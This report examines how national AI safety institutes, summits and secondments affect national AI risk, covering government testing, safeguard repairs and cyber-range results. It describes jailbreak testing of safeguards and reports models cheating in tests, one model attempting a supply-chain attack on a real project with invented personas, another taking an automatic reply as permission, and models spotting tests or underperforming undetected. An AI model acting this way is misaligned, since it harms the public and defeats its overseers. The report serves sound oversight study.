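# How national AI safety institutes and government summits affect national AI risk

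## What are AI safety institutes, AI summits and secondments meant to do?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government about them, usually without the power to block a release. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and others followed. AI summits, which began the same month, are international meetings where governments and AI companies agree on declarations and voluntary promises. A secondment is a temporary posting of an outside expert to a government body, during which the expert's home employer keeps their job open or pays their salary. Governments turned to all three largely because a few private companies hold most of the knowledge needed to judge advanced AI.

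Those companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 they ran most of the safety tests on such models themselves. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues for a public tester because nobody outside the companies could verify their results, and because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only a government can use. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In practice this meant testing models, doing research, and passing information between companies, officials and other countries.

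Much of the interest is in pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release. Testers check whether the model can, for example, help an attacker with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, deceive its operators, or copy itself to other machines. They also attack its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. The department accepted that tests might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities, and it said in advance that the institute would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for a decision to release one.

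A testing body needs access to models, and where no law grants it, access depends on the companies' consent. At summits, heads of government can publicly ask companies for access and ask other countries for help with shared methods. The body also needs engineers and scientists, and must compete for them with richly funded AI companies. Secondments are one way to find staff. The department thanked the companies and civil society organisations that had offered to lend people, and *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes secondments between countries to help those with few specialists.

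### From a British taskforce to an international network

In April 2023 the British government under Rishi Sunak announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million in funding. The leading AI companies later promised it priority access to their models. In November Sunak hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, and his government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with the taskforce's researchers as its first staff. Governments at the summit also agreed to a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with AISI as secretariat.

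By February 2024 the United States and Japan had appointed heads for their own institutes, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison of the early institutes by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network of institutes, and 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that others joined later.

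The UK's AISI, its US counterpart and the international network of institutes have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. By November 2026 NIST called the same office the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though CAISI remains the more convenient label. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the network's current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, which announced its institute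 only in late 2025, kept "safety" in the name. These name changes are weak evidence that the bodies' work changed, and the tests they ran are better evidence.

### Size and legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of the national institutes. In November 2026 it said it had more than 100 technical specialists, as well as policy and operations staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity, and more than £15 million for research grants. The government had promised it more money that October, in a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American office is far smaller. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). AAP, the Australian news agency, reported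 that David Pocock, an independent senator, had asked the responsible minister why Australia's institute would receive so little compared with its peers.

| Body | Start | Parent | Money | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
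| CAISI (US) | First head appointed February 2024 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | US$10 million a year (November 2026) | Associated Press |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Announced late 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | AAP |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |

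Even the British sum is small compared with what AI companies spend. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. That is more than two hundred times AISI's annual budget.

Legally, AISI is a directorate of a government department. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", and it sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. CAISI also relies on developers' agreement, and its tasks since 2025 include making voluntary agreements with them, according to SSTI, an American science policy organisation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security envisages the government having access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*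 notes that the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or clearance. CAISI has no statute of its own, though a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to provide one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU AI Office is the main exception. It enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers and impose sanctions, so the Centre for Future Generations argues that it is not really a safety institute. Elsewhere the British pattern is common. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to have a model evaluated. Australia may move away from this pattern. In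 November 2026, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed a separate regulator that could penalise companies and require them to report security incidents (Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026).

### Why a country without frontier developers still carries the risk

National AI risk is the expected harm from AI to people in one country over a stated period, wherever the AI was built. "Expected" has its sense from probability theory. For each kind of harmful event one multiplies the chance that it happens in the period, p, by the harm it would do in that country, h, and then adds up the products:

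R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths to that year's total, as many as a hazard that kills ten people every year. A government can therefore reduce R by making an event less likely or less harmful, and an event that has not yet happened can account for a large part of the total.

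AI can harm people in a country wherever its developer is based. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but people everywhere use them or are harmed by how others use them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, and the images may then appear in any country where the model is available. Borders matter even less for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the performance of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital in Leeds or Perth may be in another country, as may the model's developer.

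The risk varies somewhat between countries, depending on how much each relies on AI, how exposed its computer systems are and how well it can respond. A country that hosts AI laboratories has additional risks, such as the theft of their models, but it also has powers that other countries lack. Schwab and colleagues observe that the countries in their study must govern models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

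An institute in such a country can therefore lower national risk in three ways. One is to persuade foreign developers to change their models or safeguards. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, the change protects people everywhere, so testing in London may make Australians safer. But the developer has to agree to the change, and it does little about copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

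The country can also strengthen its own defences without permission from other countries. In the October 2026 package, the Treasury set aside £165 million for defence against biological threats, more than the new money for AISI, along with £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Two earlier British pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It is unclear how many of those an attacker could have exploited. A government could also run such a programme without a safety institute.

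The remaining route is to work through other governments, above all those that do have jurisdiction over developers. This route includes summits, the network of institutes and shared technical standards. It has the widest reach and is probably the slowest.

### The causal chain

Every claim that these instruments protect a country depends on a chain of events. First, a national safety community, meaning the researchers, think tanks, campaigners, funders and officials in a country who work to reduce serious AI risk, presses for a new body. The body then tests models and produces findings. A developer or a government acts on those findings, which makes some harm less likely or less severe. If any step fails, the public is no safer by this path, even if the other steps are done well.

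People who evaluate public programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. For example, parents at a primary school press the council about traffic, and the council sends an engineer to measure it. An output is what a body produces, such as the engineer's report on speeds. An outcome is what others do differently because of the output, such as the council laying speed humps after reading the report. The impact is the resulting change in harm or risk, which here would be a drop in injuries if fewer children are then hurt. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the report. If the council had already planned humps for the following year, the report made the road safer only one year earlier. Attribution means showing that a given actor caused the result, and how much of it. In this example, that requires dividing the credit between the parents, the engineer and the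 local newspaper that ran a story about a near miss.

The terms output, outcome and impact also apply to an episode in November 2026. AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques to be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, asked the companies to be open about risks and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The letter is an output. The cabinet committee and the requests are outcomes if Burnham would have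 acted differently without the letter. This is hard to know, because he had spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack had forced services of the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. There had not yet been time for any impact.

An outsider can observe much of such a chain. Campaigners publish their demands, and funders often publish their grants. Institutes publish some findings and keep others confidential, so CAISI's silence in 2026 does not prove that it had stopped testing. Changes to laws and budgets are public, but changes to a model's safeguards are visible only if the developer or the tester discloses them. An outsider can then establish that a company changed a safeguard after a test, but can only infer that it did so because of the test. That inference is stronger if the company gives the test as its reason, and stronger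 still if the company had no other reason to make the change.

The reduction in harm has to be inferred almost entirely. Schwab and colleagues cite a database that recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The institutes could still be useful despite this rise, because use of AI also grew and the number might have been higher without them. Incident counts don't help with rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and an institute's work cuts that to 1 per cent. The probability of three years without a catastrophe would be about 94 per cent without the institute and 97 per cent with it, so three such years would hardly show whether the institute had halved the risk. Evidence of impact has to come from more direct effects of an institute's work, such as how much longer a skilled attacker needs to break a safeguard after a developer has repaired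 it.

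## What has government testing changed in AI models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired safeguards that British or American government testers defeated, and both companies have described the repairs publicly. There seems to be no public account of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings. As far as outsiders can tell, testing has mostly affected how well developers protect their models and has had little effect on which models they release.

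### How a test runs

The developer first gives the institute access to the model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, this access sometimes comes before public release. The version AISI tests may also have different safeguards from the one customers get.

Testers then measure what the model can do with some of its safeguards removed, because a safeguard can hide an ability. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still be able to give detailed information about them, and an attacker who got past the refusal could use that information.

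In biology and chemistry, AISI asks each model more than 280 open-ended questions per subject, on which people with doctorates score roughly 40 to 50 per cent. It also has models write instructions for laboratory work and has checked some of them in a real laboratory. Other studies involve people. In one, non-experts who used frontier models to plan a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet. For cybersecurity, AISI uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack over many steps. AISI usually repeats each task because a model's performance varies between attempts.

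The testers attack the model with its safeguards switched on. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. They report what they find privately to the developer, who fixes it, and then the testers attack again.

A small testing team can find more flaws in the time it has if the developer reveals how its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, model versions with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including completely unprotected models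 and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag harmful conversations. But as OpenAI points out, some flaws found this way would be much harder for criminals to discover. The number of flaws in a report is therefore a poor measure of how much danger the public was in.

### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and uses websites on a customer's behalf. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access and to impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

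CAISI had seen an early version of ChatGPT Agent, but it attacked the released product. OpenAI's own tests had therefore missed the flaws, and customers were already using the product. Only part of the government's testing work fits the description given by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who said when the Trends Report came out that the government worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

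AISI's collaboration with OpenAI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about weekly, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its classifiers. It also used AISI's jailbreaks as a benchmark for its monitoring system. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a general attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished.

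Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, to test on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of these individually. For one, it decided that a patch would be inadequate and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is a bigger change than any OpenAI describes, although Anthropic does not say how much harder the new system was to defeat. Google DeepMind widened its research agreement with AISI in December 2025, but the detailed public accounts of repairs come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

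Almost everything known about these repairs comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies for details. NIST (2025) stated that the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research. All of these organisations benefit from this account, because it makes the companies look responsible and the institutes look useful. Their agreement is still some evidence for it, as is the companies' willingness to admit flaws in their own products. Outsiders cannot check the claim that a repair took one day.

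It is harder to know what would have happened without government testing. OpenAI had other testers, who spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards in three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. One of these people might have found the same weaknesses later. The ChatGPT Agent case is the strongest evidence that the institutes made a difference, because OpenAI had already tested and released the product, and finding the flaws required experts in both conventional computer security and AI. Even in that case, CAISI may only have helped OpenAI fix the flaws sooner. That could still matter a great deal if a criminal would otherwise have found them first.

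### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The previous section suggested that the time a skilled attacker needs would be good evidence of impact. AISI's Trends Report gives one such figure, comparing two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The same job on the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

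This figure comes from two models and one category of misuse. AISI does not name the models or say whether the same company made both. AISI's other results show that the increase was not general, although a UK government press release made it sound like a general trend by describing it as happening "between model generations". AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. They broke some recent systems with simple methods that anyone could look up, and often found it much easier to get requests outside biology through. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others took about five hours.

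The comparison also does not show that AISI caused the gain. AISI says that the strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on the effort and money that companies put into them. In a separate comparison, it found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). Several companies added new layers of protection in this period, including Anthropic's classifiers. AISI helped to test those classifiers, so part of the company effort may have been a response to its findings, but two attack times are not enough to measure that part.

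It would help to have times for the same product before and after a repair, preferably from testers not involved in the repair. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give such figures in their 2025 accounts. It would also help to know how safeguards developed at companies that did not work with an institute. If those safeguards improved just as fast, the institutes probably made little difference.

The gain may not last, either. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, according to its list of publications. An attacker with such a tool would need far less expert time, though defenders can also use it to find weaknesses. AISI had said it would publish the Trends Report regularly, but it had listed no second edition by 26 October 2026, so the 40-fold figure is about a year old.

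### The cyber tests of 2026

AISI's most prominent tests in 2026 concerned hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published its results soon afterwards. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

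A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

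The older ranges had become too easy, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contained no planted route for an attacker. It simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research, with automated protection on its machines. The model had to gain administrative control of the research systems without instructions on how to do so. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

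On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The counts for this range come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

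| Range | Model | Runs solved | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Shah |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Shah |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Mathur |
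| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

With ten attempts for each version, chance could explain much of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but not plausibly the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

It is less clear what these results mean for real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human defenders were watching the network. Zero Energy was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Because of a configuration error, the models could also reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies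 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Other conditions make the tests understate what a model can do, most importantly a lack of time. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. For the Trends Report, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the software tools around one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers who see a model shortly before its release may have no time for such work. AISI also says it often cannot retrain a model for a particular task, which a determined attacker might do. A test before release can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one.

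### An incident caused by testing

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks sometimes cheated, which it defined as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Within a week, models that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people.

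AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes tests in which staff compared a new cyber range with an existing one, running seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, a model acted on the live internet outside the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

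In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts a product that the eventual target relies on. The model invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on human vigilance.

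AISI's test setup made this possible. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such behaviour, and had no system to monitor the runs live. A mistake in some of the instructions also led models to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. According to OpenAI's account, the instructions named the networks that the models could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

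Other testers had made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted that models in their own tests had broken into outside organisations. AISI is meant to reduce risk, but its testing exposed members of the public to some, and any estimate of its benefit should subtract this. AISI has since tightened its rules. It said staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and that it would monitor tests live and check that models could solve each task by the intended route. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

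### Testing GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested whether the model would attempt supply-chain attacks too, this time in a simulation. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

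These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The results may differ because the tests measured different things. AISI's 29.2 per cent counts completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it were no more willing to try. But AISI also found more unauthorised activity of other kinds, such as creating fake identities. Perhaps Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work and worse in a difficult hacking exercise. If so, OpenAI's average would obscure the kind of situation AISI was looking for.

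According to AISI, the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated and changed its behaviour. This problem affects most tests of model behaviour. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that deliberately underperformed. It found none, although in a few cases a model detected that it was in a test and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a closed part of AISI's research system had identified the organisation running it and inferred the identity of a staff member.

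A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes it look too safe. It may also behave worse, for example by attacking a target because it believes that nobody can get hurt. AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 had believed this in July. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for clues, but this may become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and that it could underperform on purpose without being detected when researchers told it to.

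### Did any release change?

The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic changed the safeguards that customers received. There is much less evidence that government testing has changed whether, when or to whom a company releases a model.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release when it announced the model. AISI published its test results after that announcement, so they could support the decision but could not have prompted it unless AISI had shared them privately beforehand. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and had also completed one of AISI's cyber ranges. These different decisions about similarly capable models suggest that the companies'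 own policies influenced release more than the test results did.

OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber ability at which its safety policy requires special safeguards. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to let government agencies test the model. It then released Astra on 3 September with new monitoring for harmful behaviour. OpenAI attributes these measures to its experience of using Astra internally and to an earlier incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At the launch, Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers had found the model exceeding its permitted scope.

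In December, AISI announced that Astra could break into Zero Energy. It had tested the model with its cyber classifiers switched off, so OpenAI could reasonably reply that its standard safeguards block such attacks for ordinary customers. AISI accepted that the safeguards are designed to do this, but added that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. Astra had been on sale for almost three months by the time of the announcement, and AISI had no power to make OpenAI delay the release until the company had settled the matter.

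## What have governments done with the institutes' findings?

The British government has used AISI's findings mainly to warn businesses about cyberattacks and to help defend its own computer systems. It has not introduced the law it promised in 2024 on the most powerful AI models, and AISI still has no statutory powers.

### Warnings after the cyber tests

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview had the quickest documented effect. Technology secretary Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she quoted AISI's judgement that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". She asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse responding to an attack and consider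 insurance. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar appeal in the Financial Times, according to *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* by the trade association techUK.

The letter quotes the finding, so ministers clearly used AISI's work. They might have written to businesses without it, since Anthropic had publicised the model's abilities and Kendall also mentioned OpenAI's expanding cyber programme. With AISI's test, Kendall did not have to rely on a company's claims about the danger. The test made little difference to the advice itself. According to techUK, the government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against conventional ones.

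Later in April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked AI companies to help build the "national cyber shield" described in Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. The shield received money in the October package. The UK government also invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and promised £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized firms. The cybersecurity industry liked the government's response to Mythos, according to PoliticsHome, although the details of the shield were unclear. The government presented these measures as a response to AI cyber threats in general, so AISI's test is a plausible influence on them but not a documented cause.

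The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results in December much as ministers had responded to Mythos. It warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, disconnect systems that did not need the internet and retire old systems they could not maintain. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged the advice was not new and said that only the urgency had changed. The public benefit therefore depends on how many organisations finally follow the advice, and there seems to be no published figure.

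### Searching government systems for flaws

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced a wider set of measures in a speech at Imperial College London. He and two other ministers would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The three ministers shared responsibility partly because the government had abolished AISI's original parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and divided its work among other ministries, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* explains.

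The new programme builds on two pilots. In the first, staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search the government's published source code for flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings. The worst could have exposed data or let an outsider run their own code on a government service. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the organisers found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The models cost only £13,000 to run, but they flagged possible flaws much faster than staff could confirm them. Some findings were already known, and other protections had made them harmless.

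*1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents for a total of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government has since provided another £24 million to extend the work, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. The departments' repairs are better evidence of lower national risk than a letter to businesses, because they removed flaws that an attacker could have used. But the total overstates the gain if many of the flaws were minor or already harmless.

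AISI specialists took part in the first pilot, and the government's account cites AISI's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. The organisers also confirmed AISI's finding that, with a well-designed process, many models close to the frontier are about equally good at scanning code. But the account does not say that a particular AISI finding prompted the pilot. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos could find flaws in software, so the government had another reason to try the same thing on its own code.

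Narayan also said that the government had cut the time it took to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The Mythos test cannot have caused this, because the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* had already given the same figures on 26 February 2026. They come from a monitoring service that the government promised in January 2025 and that scans 6,000 public bodies with commercial and in-house tools.

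These median repair times also cover only faults in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Such a fault can let a criminal redirect people from a government website to a fake one. The median repair time for other weaknesses fell from 53 days to 32, a useful but much smaller improvement.

### Planning for AI incidents

Narayan also announced plans for incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation. The culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to contain such an incident and support the people it affected. He cited real incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent accessed information without authorisation on an Australian government website while researching spending on medicines, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. AISI's research on cheating had pointed to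 the same danger in July, but reports of the speech link the plans to the incidents, one of which happened during AISI's own tests, rather than to that research.

The government was also considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, through changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Reports of the announcement don't give an AISI finding as the reason for this either. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, as saying that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Any duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

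This matters because the victim may know little about what happened. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can report that its systems failed, but the developer may hold the records that show what the agent did and whether it has done the same elsewhere. Under a rule that covered only the hospital, the government would get that information only if the developer volunteered it.

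Some companies preferred limited regulation. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

By the end of November the government had put more money into defence but had still not announced any obligation on AI developers. 10 Downing Street said the Budget had provided a further £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils. The cyber bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. Ministers promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services. Andy Burnham also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, after the attack on the work and pensions ministry rather than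 after a test by AISI.

### The AI bill that Britain has not passed

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In the King's Speech that July, the new government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It also intended to give AISI a permanent basis in law. Observers expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, but the government did not publish one.

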